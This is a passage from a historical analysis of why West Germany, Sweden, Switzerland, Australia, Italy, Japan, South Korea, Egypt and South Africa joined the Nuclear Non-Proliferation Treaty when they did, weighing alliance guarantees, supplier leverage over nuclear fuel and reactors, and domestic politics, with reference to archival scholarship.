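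Some West German leaders also wanted a permanent assurance about a future European force, which the United States had accepted provided that Britain or France belonged to it. American officials suspected a larger issue behind such requests. The National Security Archive's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967), a briefing paper for President Johnson's visit to West Germany in April 1967, attributes all the objections to a reluctance to give up access to nuclear weapons for ever without some progress towards reunification. No American guarantee could provide that progress, because the Soviet Union was blocking it.

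West Germany gained the most on inspections, because the superpowers let Euratom keep its own inspectors. Johnson joked that the Germans had practically written the treaty.

But Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger did not sign. He led a coalition of the two largest political groups, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats, which disagreed about the treaty from the outset. The Wilson Center's *The Federal Republic of Germany and the NPT, 1967-1969*, which introduces a set of West German government papers, describes the dispute. Franz Josef Strauss, the finance minister and leader of the Christian Democrats' Bavarian sister party, told Kiesinger in February 1967 that he would fight the treaty, and later threatened to break up the coalition over it. Willy Brandt, the Social Democratic foreign minister, urged Kiesinger in July 1968 to sign by early autumn, arguing that the credibility of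 West Germany's policy of détente depended on it. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in August worsened the dispute, and Kiesinger put off the decision until after the next election.

Gerzhoy's best evidence of an American threat is a warning that Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, gave in February 1968 to Rainer Barzel, the leader of the Christian Democrats in parliament. Rostow said that if West Germany refused the treaty and built a bomb, it would tear the alliance apart and might well be destroyed. Gerzhoy thinks the pressure then became impossible to resist. Lanoszka replies that West Germany had already decided against a bomb of its own, and that Barzel apparently left the threat out of his written summary for Kiesinger. He also doubts that the United States had much economic leverage. It had been pressing West Germany to buy American arms to offset the cost of keeping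 troops there, but in the first year of the 1964 agreement West Germany paid only $267 million of the $1.14 billion due.

The Wilson Center's papers give Lanoszka some further support. In late August 1968 Kiesinger asked his diplomats what would happen if West Germany refused to sign. Swidbert Schnippenkötter, the disarmament commissioner, expected some annoyance in Washington and little real damage. Wilhelm Grewe, the ambassador to NATO, thought the treaty's failure would be good for the alliance, though he admitted there would be a severe crisis if West Germany caused the failure. Both men opposed the treaty and had a reason to play down the risks. But it is hard to believe they would have written this way if the government had understood Rostow's remark as an ultimatum.

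Brandt became chancellor after the election of September 1969, and West Germany signed the treaty on 28 November. The Nixon administration was applying little pressure by then, and according to one American document, the "absence of pressure" helped reduce West German resistance. Brandt wanted better relations with Eastern Europe, but the Soviet bloc would not take this policy seriously unless West Germany joined the treaty, accepted Poland's western border and stopped shunning governments that recognised East Germany. The signature was therefore partly a concession to West Germany's main enemy, which we would not expect if the American alliance had decided the matter.

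The alliance did make permanent refusal very unattractive. In mid-1968 Brandt's adviser Egon Bahr thought West Germany plainly could not risk acting against its allies as well as without them. Even Kiesinger admitted in private that his country would have to sign in the end. Lanoszka accepts this evidence but describes the pressure as a general fear of isolation, which seems right. That fear made West Germany likely to sign eventually, but it signed in 1969 because the government changed.

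West Germany took another five and a half years to become a member. It had attached a note and a declaration to its signature, setting out its conditions. The Euratom states without nuclear weapons would not ratify until Euratom and the IAEA had agreed on how to divide the inspections, and the two bodies signed an agreement only in April 1973. Opponents in the West German parliament were still arguing about NATO nuclear sharing when parliament voted on ratification in February 1974. West Germany, Belgium, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands all ratified on 2 May 1975, three days before the first review conference opened. West Germany issued another declaration when it joined, which *Bonn und die Bombe* (Kuentzel 2014) reprints with the earlier documents.

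### Sweden, Switzerland and Australia

Sweden had worked on nuclear weapons since the 1940s and had no formal ally. In 1963, Prime Minister Tage Erlander tied Sweden's restraint to West Germany's and said he hoped that a great-power agreement would "spare the Government from facing this issue". The treaty was that agreement, and Sweden signed it in August 1968 and ratified it in January 1970, about six weeks after West Germany signed.

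This looks like regional reciprocity, although Sweden did not insist on much of it. Sweden signed more than a year before West Germany and was bound by the treaty for five years while West Germany was not. Its weapons work was already ending; the last year was 1969 in Lanoszka's data and 1972 according to Verdier. *Nuclear Politics* classes Sweden as a loose ally, meaning that it may have expected some American help in a war with the Soviet Union. But no defence treaty obliged anyone to help, and the United States had no formal guarantee to withdraw. Sweden's case shows that a state capable of building nuclear weapons could join early without such a guarantee.

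Switzerland was also neutral but took much longer to join. It signed in November 1969, the same month as West Germany, and ratified only in March 1977. It too had explored nuclear weapons, until about 1970 by Lanoszka's dates. Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, a chapter of *Signing Away the Bomb*, uses the Swiss and Australian decisions to illustrate his argument that states hold back until they expect others to comply. The Swiss timing fits, since Switzerland's neighbours West Germany and Italy had joined in 1975. Switzerland had no ally that could hurry it by threatening to withdraw protection. But Sweden had none either and joined seven years earlier, so we cannot predict how quickly a state would join from its lack of a guarantee.

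Australia had a guarantee through its 1951 treaty with the United States and New Zealand, but the United States did not back it up by deploying forces in the region. Lanoszka records that Australia tried to get tactical nuclear weapons from Britain between 1956 and 1963 and then began to develop its own nuclear capability. China tested a bomb in 1964. In January 1968 Britain announced that it would withdraw its forces from Southeast Asia, and the United States was beginning to think about leaving Vietnam.

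John Gorton, who became prime minister that month, did not want to give up the nuclear option for 25 years without knowing how the region would develop. Officials at the Australian Atomic Energy Commission were confident that they could build a weapon "on short notice", according to the National Security Archive. Australia signed in February 1970, once West Germany and Japan had done so, but Gorton said that the country would not be bound until it ratified the treaty. His government planned a 500-megawatt power reactor, looked for ways around the treaty and made a secret nuclear cooperation agreement with France.

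Australia's Labor Party won the election of December 1972 and ratified the treaty the following month. Labor favoured disarmament and wanted to spend money on universal health care and free university education. Lanoszka finds no sign that American coercion decided the matter. American protection does not explain the decision well either, since the United States was pulling out of Vietnam and improving its relations with China, which should have made Australians more anxious about being abandoned. Some Australian leaders, however, worried less about abandonment than about being dragged into an American war. Even so, Australia is a fairly clear case of domestic politics deciding when a state joined.

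### Why some protected states were slow

Verdier writes that, with few exceptions, the European members of NATO and the Soviet bloc were ready to sign and ratify the treaty when it was offered to them. The dates in Lanoszka's book do not fit this claim very well.

| State | Nuclear-armed ally | Signed | Became a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | United States | 1968 | 1969 |
| Norway | United States | 1968 | 1969 |
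| Czechoslovakia | Soviet Union | 1968 | 1969 |
| Romania | Soviet Union | 1968 | 1970 |
| Sweden | None | 1968 | 1970 |
| Australia | United States | 1970 | 1973 |
| Belgium | United States | 1968 | 1975 |
| Netherlands | United States | 1968 | 1975 |
| West Germany | United States | 1969 | 1975 |
| Switzerland | None | 1969 | 1977 |

Belgium and the Netherlands, which had a nuclear ally, ratified the treaty five years after Sweden, which had none. Japan and South Korea, also protected, ratified only in the mid-1970s. These delays would be odd if guarantees made it easy to give up nuclear weapons.

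Belgium and the Netherlands signed in 1968 but waited for Euratom and the IAEA to agree on inspections before ratifying. Doubts about American protection cannot explain their delay. Neither country appears in Lanoszka's data as having had a weapons programme, and he treats both as harmless. West Germany ratified on the same day, which suggests that inspections also explain much of its delay after 1969. The treaty threatened these countries' nuclear industries as well as any option to build weapons, and a promise to defend them against the Soviet Union did not protect those industries.

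The treaty could look very different to a protected state outside Euratom, such as Norway. Norway shared a border with the Soviet Union, but it hosted no American bases and in 1957 had refused to have nuclear weapons on its soil. If having more American troops nearby made a state readier to join, Norway should have joined after West Germany, but it joined six years earlier. Lanoszka attributes Norway's lack of interest in a bomb to domestic politics and to terrain that made invasion difficult. Norway had a nuclear industry, and had run a small reprocessing plant in the 1960s, but it had no Euratom arrangements to defend.

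The slow ratifications count against the claim that protection made states join quickly. They do not show that protection failed to restrain those states, since none of the slow European allies built a bomb while it waited. Because American protection covered West Germany both before and after it joined the treaty, the guarantee gave it a reason to do without a bomb but no reason to ratify quickly.

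## 1974–1977: nuclear fuel as leverage on Italy, Japan and South Korea

The United States deliberately avoided pressing West Germany over the treaty in 1969. President Richard Nixon had told his National Security Council in January that he wanted no "arm twisting" of other states. Henry Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 6* (1969) relayed the order to the government a week later. The United States would ratify and sound hopeful that others would follow, but officials were not to press anyone, least of all West Germany. On the same day, the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 13* (1969) requested a study of how the United States could influence the decisions of key countries, so Nixon had not ruled out influence. He used American influence on Japan to discourage ratification.

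Japan had signed the treaty in 1970 but not ratified it. In January 1972 its prime minister, Eisaku Sato, visited Nixon in California and asked whether Japan should ratify. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020), a study based on declassified diplomatic records, reports that Nixon said each country must decide for itself and that the United States was applying no pressure. He added that Japan "might take its time" and so keep any potential enemy concerned, then asked Sato to forget the remark. Sato answered that only a technical question about inspections was holding Japan up and that all Japanese abhorred nuclear weapons. Nixon still said again that Japan should give its neighbours some cause for worry, evidently with China in mind.

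Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, privately repeated this advice to Sato in June 1972, although the State Department had been urging Kissinger to support the treaty publicly while he was in Japan. In February 1973 he told Sato to ignore anyone who said otherwise. The United States was more interested in keeping open the option of a Japanese bomb than Japan was, the reverse of what we might expect from a protector and its ally.

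### India's test

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. India had never joined the treaty, so the test did not violate it. But the plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and the test made the treaty look ineffective.

India's test first weakened support for the treaty in countries that had signed but not ratified it. O'Mahoney finds that the test made people expect more states to build bombs and doubt that the existing rules could stop them. It also made others more willing to listen to officials and politicians who wanted to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. By July, American policymakers were asking whether the treaty was dead.

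The second effect was to reverse American policy. Five days after the test, Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, ordered a review of whether the United States should press other countries to join. At a meeting on 8 August, the day before Nixon left office, Winston Lord, the State Department's head of policy planning, argued that the treaty was the United States' main worldwide tool and that it specifically banned peaceful nuclear explosions. Fred Ikle, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, added that a government would find it harder to decide on a bomb once it had ratified. Kissinger doubted that American action could make anyone ratify. Ikle proposed concentrating on Italy and Japan, which he thought were close to a decision and might ratify if nuclear supplies depended on membership.

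The same review led to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which the main exporting countries agreed on common limits to their sales. An exporter that imposes conditions alone may lose the customer to a less demanding competitor. The Soviet Union supported the idea, and the group was meeting in London by 1975. O'Mahoney mentions one view of the new policy, in which the group was meant to restrain sellers while the drive for ratifications dealt with buyers.

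The political scientist Eliza Gheorghe offers a more general explanation for the tighter market. According to a summary by ISSF, a review forum for scholars of international security, she argues that how easily states can get nuclear help from abroad depends on how intensely the great powers compete, and that it was harder to get during détente. This fits the Soviet Union's support for the suppliers' group. But détente was well under way before India's nuclear test in May 1974, and Nixon was still telling his allies to do as they liked. Détente may have made it possible for suppliers to cooperate, but it took the Indian test to persuade them to do so.

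Canada changed its policy even more sharply than the United States did. In December 1974 it announced much stricter conditions for nuclear exports, and by March 1975 it was refusing new deals with countries that had not ratified the treaty. Coe and Vaynman's theory of superpower collusion does not account for this, since Canada was not a superpower and had no nuclear weapons. Its part in India's test had embarrassed it, and other countries needed its nuclear industry.

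### Italy

The April 1973 agreement between Euratom and the IAEA had settled Italy's main practical objection to the treaty, and Italy could have ratified soon afterwards, but the Indian test reopened the question. Articles by Roberto Gaja, the foreign ministry's most senior official, and Achille Albonetti, a nuclear expert, set off weeks of argument in the Italian press, along with a collection of essays that included a call for an Italian bomb. Roberto Ducci, the ministry's director of political affairs, said the test had complicated the plan to send the treaty to parliament. West German diplomats began to suspect that Italy might never send it.

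Ducci also had a commercial argument. In May 1974 he saw no sign that the United States would withhold nuclear fuel if Italy delayed, and he pointed out that it was still supplying countries outside the treaty. In February 1975 he still argued that Italy would be better off outside, where it would face lighter inspection. Verdier writes that the superpowers had already removed this advantage. If so, Ducci, one of Italy's most senior diplomats, had not noticed the change.

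American officials tried to persuade the Italian government to ratify the treaty. After the oil embargo of October 1973, Italy wanted many more nuclear power stations. The head of Enel, the state electricity company, asked several American officials, including President Gerald Ford, for help in financing the expansion. The State Department advised Kissinger to link loans from the Export-Import Bank, the American government's export lender, to prompt ratification. In January 1975 Ikle warned an Italian diplomat that if Italy did not ratify, Congress would intervene and Italy's nuclear cooperation and credit could suffer.

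Canada was more direct. When Prime Minister Pierre Trudeau visited Rome in March 1975, the Italian prime minister, Aldo Moro, and foreign minister, Mariano Rumor, told him that Italy badly wanted to buy Canadian natural uranium. The Canadians promised only that they would consider the request seriously once Italy had ratified both the treaty and the safeguards agreement.

Italy meanwhile looked for a way to keep its fuel without joining the treaty. Its supply arrangements required the level of inspection that the new Euratom agreement provided, but that agreement applied only to treaty members, so Italy asked for a waiver. It was told that the agreement would not enter into force for anyone until all the states concerned, including Italy, had joined. Italy was asking to be inspected, so inspection was no longer the real obstacle. The treaty's opponents still wanted to avoid promising not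 to build a bomb.

The Italian Senate approved the treaty on 23 April 1975, and Italy ratified it on 2 May with its Euratom partners. Moro told Italy's ambassador in Tokyo that the Western countries supplying its uranium had "unmistakably conditioned their deliveries to our ratification". Mariano Rumor also tied the decision directly to the need for an assured long-term fuel supply. In July Gaja, by then ambassador in Washington, used his first official call to make sure there would be no cut-off of enriched uranium.

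Moro was explaining himself to Gaja, one of his own diplomats, who had been among the treaty's chief opponents. Because he wasn't addressing voters, he was less likely to be blaming foreigners for a decision he expected to be unpopular, as politicians sometimes do. The American ambassador in Rome thought the pressure had worked by getting the ministers above Gaja and Ducci to pay attention to a matter the two men had largely been handling themselves. He thought it had not changed the two men's own views at all.

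Italy's European partners probably mattered as well. The West German and Dutch parliaments had approved the treaty before the Indian test, so O'Mahoney rejects earlier claims that American pressure afterwards brought those countries in. But their new inspection arrangements could not begin without Italy, so they had their own reason to want it to stop delaying. Even without a threat to its uranium supply, Italy might have found it awkward to hold up four other countries for long. The threat is the better documented of the two causes, and the one Moro and Rumor themselves gave.

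### Japan

In June 1974 Sato's successor, Kakuei Tanaka, said publicly that Japan was seriously reconsidering whether to ratify the treaty. The director of Japan's Nuclear Materials Control Center told the Americans that people on the right of the governing Liberal Democratic Party now commonly argued in the open for keeping a nuclear option, which no politician or official would have done two months earlier.

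Japanese supporters of the treaty mainly argued that a country outside it would eventually risk losing its American fuel. The United States undermined this argument in June by announcing that it would supply reactors and fuel to Egypt and Israel, neither of which had ratified the treaty. Kinji Moriyama, the head of Japan's Science and Technology Agency, immediately cited the two deals as proof that Japan did not need the treaty to secure its fuel.

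Nixon's advice to Sato had also become known. In September 1974 Masahiro Nishibori, a Japanese disarmament diplomat, told American officials that opponents of ratification in the governing party relied largely on the claim that the United States did not want it. He thought even a low-key remark by Ford, who was due to visit Tokyo in November, would persuade Tanaka to go ahead. Ford and Kissinger did assure the Japanese that they wanted Japan to ratify, but the doubts lasted. In February 1975 the American embassy reported a growing feeling in Tokyo that the United States no longer cared. On 24 February the deputy secretary of state, Robert Ingersoll, formally told the Japanese ambassador that Kissinger wanted Japan to ratify as soon as possible.

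Sato had never seemed attracted to Nixon's idea. He won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1974. According to *Sato's Nobel Speech*, a memorandum Peter Rodman wrote for Kissinger, Sato used his address in Oslo that December to urge Japan to ratify the treaty.

American officials also encouraged Japan to worry about its fuel, though they never said that supplies would stop. Ingersoll said that ratification would give Japan more weight in its dealings with supplier countries. In September 1975 Kissinger told the Japanese government that ratification would simplify American exports of certain nuclear materials and equipment. In early 1976 Ikle told visiting members of the Diet, Japan's parliament, that Congress would find it much easier to support nuclear trade with treaty members.

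The United States' treatment of other customers made these hints more believable. After Congress criticised the Egyptian and Israeli deals, the Ford administration demanded inspection of every nuclear facility in both countries. Israel backed away from its deal, possibly because it did not want inspectors at the Dimona reactor, which was part of its weapons programme. The Egyptian deal was delayed until after Japan had ratified. In November 1975 the Nuclear Suppliers Group met in London, and an official at Japan's trade ministry reported that companies were alarmed by the increasingly strict rules for countries outside the treaty. A government representative then told a Diet committee that Japan's nuclear power industry would suffer if the country did not join. Japan ratified the treaty on 8 June 1976.

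The evidence for pressure is weaker for Japan than for Italy. Nuclear energy was only one of four main issues in the Diet's debates, and Japan was also negotiating with the IAEA over the inspections that Sato had mentioned in 1972. O'Mahoney thinks American leverage was crucial but does not claim that fuel was the only consideration. The United States was also partly undoing its own earlier advice. Without Nixon's remarks to Sato and the offers to Egypt and Israel, the Japanese opponents of ratification would have had fewer arguments.

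### South Korea

South Korea signed the treaty on the day it opened, but President Park Chung Hee had not sent it to the National Assembly for ratification. As the United States withdrew forces from Asia in the early 1970s, he began a secret nuclear weapons programme. *Bringing Seoul into the Nonproliferation Regime* (Jang, 2017) traces how he came to ratify the treaty while the programme was still running, using Korean, Canadian and American archives.

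In 1973 South Korea began negotiating with Canada for two heavy-water reactors: a CANDU, a large reactor for generating electricity, and an NRX, a research reactor of the type India used to make its plutonium. Heavy-water reactors run on natural uranium, which several countries sold, whereas the American reactors South Korea was buying needed enriched uranium from the United States. Heavy-water reactors also produce plutonium that is easier to divert, and the CANDU can be refuelled while it is running, which makes its spent fuel hard for inspectors to track. The reactors therefore appealed both to officials who wanted to depend less on the United States and to any who wanted a bomb.

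At first Canada showed little interest in whether South Korea ratified the treaty. In August 1973 its ambassador asked when ratification would happen, and the acting foreign minister replied that the National Assembly had been busy with the budget. This was not a convincing excuse, since Park controlled the Assembly, but Canada did not press further. By early May 1974 the two sides had nearly finished a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Canada required before any reactor sale.

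After the Indian test, Canada demanded tighter controls on plutonium, and its newspapers began to question its sale of reactors to Park. In November a review for the Canadian cabinet recommended considering an end to the talks. Two days later the South Korean foreign minister, Kim Dong-jo, told his Canadian counterpart that he "might" ask his government to ratify the treaty if the CANDU sale depended on it. On 12 December the Canadian cabinet still hesitated, partly because it feared losing the sale to the United States. A week later it made ratification a condition of the sale.

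| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19–20 December 1974 | Canada's cabinet makes the CANDU sale depend on ratification |
| 20 January 1975 | Canada's ambassador says that it will reconsider the sale if South Korea refuses |
| 23 January | South Korean ministers and senior officials agree to recommend ratification |
| February | The South Korean prime minister approves the recommendation |
| 4 March | Kissinger instructs the American embassy to press for ratification |
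| 7 March | Park approves; in Washington, Senator Adlai Stevenson III introduces a resolution to defer an Export-Import Bank loan for a South Korean reactor |
| 19 March | The National Assembly approves the treaty |
| 23 April | South Korea completes its ratification |

Many scholars, including Miller and Lanoszka, have credited the United States with South Korea's accession, and several have pointed to Stevenson's resolution. The Korea Economic Institute of America (2026) still attributes the accession to American leverage over technical cooperation. The order of events makes the argument about the resolution very hard to sustain. South Korea's foreign ministry told the American embassy of Park's decision on the morning of 8 March, when it was still the evening of the 7th in Washington. A Canadian diplomat had already passed on the news on 26 February, saying that Park had decided largely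 because of the reactor sale. Jang found that the resolution was only introduced in Congress, although some accounts say it passed, and it asked for a delay rather than a ban.

As far as the records show, American diplomats had not threatened South Korea behind the scenes either. In January 1975 the State Department told Canada that it had taken no specific action to make ratification a condition of any dealings with South Korea. American intelligence agencies agreed only at the end of February that South Korea had started a weapons programme. By then its prime minister had approved ratification.

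The United States may have played a small part in the decision. O'Mahoney notes the historian Lyong Choi's argument that the South Korean government believed American worries lay behind Canada's demand. If Choi is right, this belief about its protector may have made the threat seem more serious to South Korea, though the threat itself came from Canada.

South Korea's weapons programme continued after ratification, until December 1976. The country had joined the treaty partly to get reactors that would help it make plutonium, and throughout 1975 it kept trying to buy a French plant to extract the plutonium from spent fuel. Canada therefore held up the reactor deal for almost a year. It signed the nuclear cooperation agreement in January 1976, after American and Canadian pressure had led South Korea to cancel the French contract, but it never agreed to sell the NRX. The pressure that stopped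 the programme was thus separate from the pressure that brought South Korea into the treaty, and the United States did play a leading part in the later episode. American efforts elsewhere to keep countries from making their own nuclear fuel had mixed results, which Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* attributes partly to the United States' habit of putting other interests first.

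### What Article IV was worth

Before 1974, countries that refused the treaty were not excluded from nuclear trade, although the World Nuclear Association's *Safeguards to Prevent Nuclear Proliferation* describes their exclusion as part of the treaty bargain. Italy and Japan were buying fuel without having ratified, and South Korea had almost completed its purchase of a reactor. Membership began to affect their access only when Canada and the United States decided that it should.

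In these cases, peaceful nuclear technology influenced states mainly because suppliers could withhold it. Italy and Japan joined to keep supplies they already had, so they were responding to pressure. South Korea's case is closer to the treaty bargain, because the country joined to get a reactor it did not have. But Canada made ratification a condition only when the deal was nearly done, and added another condition after South Korea had ratified. Article IV did not prevent this, because it does not oblige any particular country to sell anything.

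In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (2009), Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that suppliers did not favour treaty members overall. On average, membership either made no difference to a country's chances of receiving nuclear cooperation or slightly reduced them. Suppliers used nuclear aid to strengthen their allies, to help the enemies of their enemies and, if they were democracies, to support other democracies. Fuhrmann's earlier dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), found that countries pursuing nuclear weapons were even more likely than others to receive nuclear technology.

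O'Mahoney replies that a successful threat is never carried out. Italy received nuclear supplies both before and after it joined, so comparing the two periods would suggest that joining made no difference. We would need to know what would have happened to its supplies if it had refused, and no data set can record that. The countries most afraid of losing their supplies are also the most likely to give in, so there are few cases in which a supplier has to punish a refusal.

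Another reason for caution is that Fuhrmann counted agreements, while Italy and Japan worried about deliveries. A country with a long-standing agreement could lose a uranium shipment or a loan while the number of agreements it had signed stayed the same.

O'Mahoney's reply is convincing for the three countries he studied, but it does not make the treaty bargain a convincing general explanation. Hidden threats could explain why membership seems to make no difference, but they less easily explain why suppliers would favour countries that were trying to build a bomb. Some countries also refused to join and still found sellers. West Germany agreed to help Brazil with nuclear technology in 1975, and Canada signed an agreement with Argentina only days after the one with South Korea, on easier terms. If even Canada made exceptions this soon, a determined government had some reason to think it could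 delay joining.

Suppliers also had little leverage over most of the world, where countries had no nuclear industry and no plans for one. Canada could threaten to withhold uranium from Italy because Italy was building nuclear power stations, and it could threaten to withhold a reactor from South Korea because South Korea badly wanted one. Threats against countries that depended on imports worked best when no other seller would step in, so the exporters needed an agreement among themselves. Argentina and Brazil could still play one exporter against another, and both stayed outside the treaty until the 1990s.

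## 1978–1991: Egypt, South Africa and the choices of regional rivals

Several of the best-known holdouts of the late 1970s had a rival that was also outside the treaty. Egypt had Israel, and India had Pakistan. The reciprocity argument explains this pattern. A state that gives up nuclear weapons while its rival keeps the option may one day face a nuclear-armed enemy without a bomb. For that state, this is worse than an arms race, and much worse than a region where nobody has the bomb. On this reasoning, neighbours would join the treaty together or not at all.

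Verdier's model of two rivals cannot produce this result. In it, a state that arms alone gains exactly what its rival loses, *z*, so it either wants a bomb whatever its rival does or never wants one. Suppose instead that being the only one with a bomb, which costs *c*, brings a smaller gain, *g*, and that

*g* < *c* < *z*.

If its rival stays unarmed, a state gets 0 by staying unarmed too and *g* − *c*, which is a loss, by arming. If its rival arms, the state gets −*c* by arming and −*z*, which is worse, by staying unarmed. Each state does best by copying the other, so both may stay outside the treaty for decades even though both would prefer to be inside it.

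Egypt ratified the treaty in 1981, while its rival Israel was building nuclear weapons outside it. If states joined only when their rivals did, Egypt would have stayed out, and rivals would have joined at about the same time.

### Egypt joins without Israel

Egypt signed the treaty in 1968 but delayed ratification for more than twelve years, citing Israel's nuclear programme. It ratified in February 1981, although Israel had still not joined and almost certainly had nuclear weapons.

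The Egyptian foreign ministry explained its decision to ratify the treaty in a statement reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication Received from Egypt in Connection with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation* (1981). Egypt was planning several nuclear power stations and expected "wholehearted assistance and support" from industrial countries under Article IV. The ministry complained that the superpowers had not stopped the arms race and that Resolution 255 gave non-nuclear states no genuine guarantee. It concluded that ratification served Egypt's "supreme national interests", provided that the treaty curbed the spread of nuclear weapons, particularly in the Middle East. This wording echoes the withdrawal clause, Article X, and may have been a quiet warning.

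In April Egypt gave the United Nations a more hopeful reason for ratifying, in a letter published as the UN General Assembly's *Establishment of a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in the Region of the Middle East* (1981). Egypt had promoted such a zone since 1974, and said it was encouraged to ratify because the Assembly, at its latest session, had supported one without objection for the first time. The resolution also invited governments in the region to make reciprocal promises not to build or acquire nuclear weapons until the zone existed, so Egypt could present its ratification as the first half of an exchange. But Israel had accepted only the aim of a zone, which did not oblige it to admit inspectors or give anything up.

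A more practical explanation is that Egypt wanted American reactors, which it had been trying to buy since Nixon's offer of 1974. According to Multinational Monitor's *Egypt Moves into Nuclear Arena* (1981), talks with the manufacturer Westinghouse stopped in 1979 because Egypt would not accept American inspection requirements. They reopened in March 1981, a month after Egypt ratified the treaty, and Egypt agreed to pay $2 billion for two 1,000-megawatt reactors. The power ministry wanted eight nuclear plants to supply 40 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. The Federation of American Scientists' guide *Egypt* concludes that, after the United States changed the terms of supply, the government ratified "with one goal in mind", a nuclear power programme.

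The quick return to negotiations supports this account. The UN vote also came shortly before ratification, but Egypt had a reason to stress diplomacy in a letter to the UN, and it asked there only for a study of the proposed zone. As in South Korea, a supplier had made membership a condition for getting a reactor. Egypt fared worse. Financing problems delayed the American reactors, and Egypt later shelved its plans. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Egypt*, a country profile that is no longer updated, lists four power reactors under construction.

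Egypt stood to gain reactors by joining, but it could still have refused if membership had made it less safe. Membership probably did not. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Egypt stopped trying to develop its own weapon in 1973. By 1981 it was already in the worst position described by the reciprocity argument, with no nuclear weapons and a nuclear-armed rival next door, and staying outside the treaty did nothing to change that. Refusing to ratify was useful only for putting pressure on Israel, and in twelve years that had not worked.

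The 1979 peace treaty with Israel also made it less dangerous for Egypt to join alone, and it brought Egypt closer to the country that sold the reactors. The Israeli research institute INSS's *Egypt's Nuclear Dilemma* describes how Egypt afterwards avoided pressing the nuclear issue so far that it endangered relations with Israel or the United States. But Egypt waited nearly two years after making peace, so the Westinghouse talks explain the date better than the peace treaty does.

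Egypt could not get Israel to join the treaty by staying outside it, and has since pressed for this as a member. The Washington Institute's *Extending the Nuclear Non-proliferation Treaty* (1995) reports that early in 1995 Egypt suggested it would oppose making the treaty permanent unless Israel joined. Israel refused. According to Al Bawaba's *Egypt Urges for Israel's Adherence to NPT* (2000), Egypt's ambassador repeated the demand at the 2000 review conference, arguing that the treaty could have no credibility in the region while one state was exempt.

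Egypt has also been slower to ratify later agreements. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *Egypt* records that it signed both the worldwide test-ban treaty and the treaty making Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1996 and has ratified neither. The test ban cannot enter into force until Egypt ratifies it, which gives Egypt some leverage. Egypt appears to be insisting again on the reciprocity it gave up in 1981.

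### South Africa builds a bomb and gives it up

South Africa had no neighbour that could build a bomb. Its white minority government feared the Soviet Union and the movements it supported in southern Africa, especially after Portugal's colonies Angola and Mozambique became independent in 1975 and Cuban troops arrived in Angola. South Africa had sent its own forces into Angola with secret American support, which Congress then cut off.

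By 1989 South Africa had six bombs and was building a seventh. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, describe a three-stage strategy. The government would first keep the bombs secret, then reveal them privately to the United States if an enemy threatened South African territory, and finally announce or test one if that brought no help. The government meant the bombs to force the United States to give South Africa the protection that West Germany and Japan had by treaty, and did not plan to use them in battle.

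From 1975 the United States tried to make South Africa join the Non-Proliferation Treaty by withholding fuel for a research reactor and refusing to refund what South Africa had already paid. In August 1977 Soviet satellites found shafts for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. After American and French threats, South Africa promised not to test, but it went on to build nuclear bombs.

*I at Least Want to Be Guilty*, a chapter from a study of coercion, argues that South African leaders believed the threats and found the sanctions painful, but did not believe that joining the treaty would end them, because other countries were also punishing South Africa for apartheid, its system of racial segregation and white rule. The title comes from Andre Buys, who later led the working group on nuclear strategy and said, "If I have to take the punishment, I at least want to be guilty."

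American policy gave South Africa's leaders reason to believe that joining the treaty would not by itself end sanctions. President Ronald Reagan tried to deal with apartheid and the nuclear programme separately, but in 1986 Congress overrode his veto and passed the Comprehensive Anti-Apartheid Act, which covered both. The American ambassador for nuclear affairs told South Africa's foreign minister, Pik Botha, that relief from the wider sanctions would depend on political reform. A South African cabinet committee had reviewed the nuclear programme in September 1985, when sanctions were already hurting the economy. It kept the limit of seven bombs, approved new facilities and never considered joining the treaty.

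The war in Angola reached a stalemate in 1987. In July 1988 South Africa asked the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union for talks about the treaty, while also negotiating an end to the war. In a September memorandum, the South African foreign ministry questioned what use a nuclear weapon would be in the sparsely populated region, and noted that it had not deterred guerrilla attacks or sanctions. An agreement in December provided for the Cubans to leave Angola and for Namibia, the former South West Africa, to become independent.

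South Africa built another warhead in 1989, so peace alone had not ended the programme. F. W. de Klerk became president that September and told a small group of ministers and officials that he intended to release Nelson Mandela, move to full democracy, dismantle the bombs and join the treaty. In November he ordered the programme to stop. De Klerk later recalled that the change in the region had left opponents of the decision without arguments. His account suggests that disarmament required the settlement in Angola, and that it happened when it did because the president changed.

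Historians disagree about whether fear of Mandela's party, the African National Congress (ANC), was another motive. *I at Least Want to Be Guilty* argues that white leaders destroyed the bombs so that the ANC would not inherit them. Van Wyk and Möser point out that De Klerk never gave this as a reason, but he had little to gain from saying so in public. They themselves cite a November 1989 record showing that South Africa's Atomic Energy Corporation wanted the country to join the treaty quickly because the ANC might come to power. The head of intelligence, Niel Barnard, later said he had worried about the ANC getting the bombs. Fear of the ANC therefore influenced officials who advised on the decision, whether or not De Klerk shared it.

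The wish to end South Africa's isolation is easier to establish. At a cabinet retreat in December 1989, after a briefing on sanctions, oil shortages and foreign debt, De Klerk said the country could hold out for another ten or fifteen years but asked whether anyone wanted that. That month the treaty's three depositary governments, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union, told South Africa they could offer little while apartheid lasted. VeSPoTec's *Disarmament dividend*, from a German research project on nuclear verification, concludes that a promise to lift sanctions is a weak tool when a country is under sanctions for several reasons.

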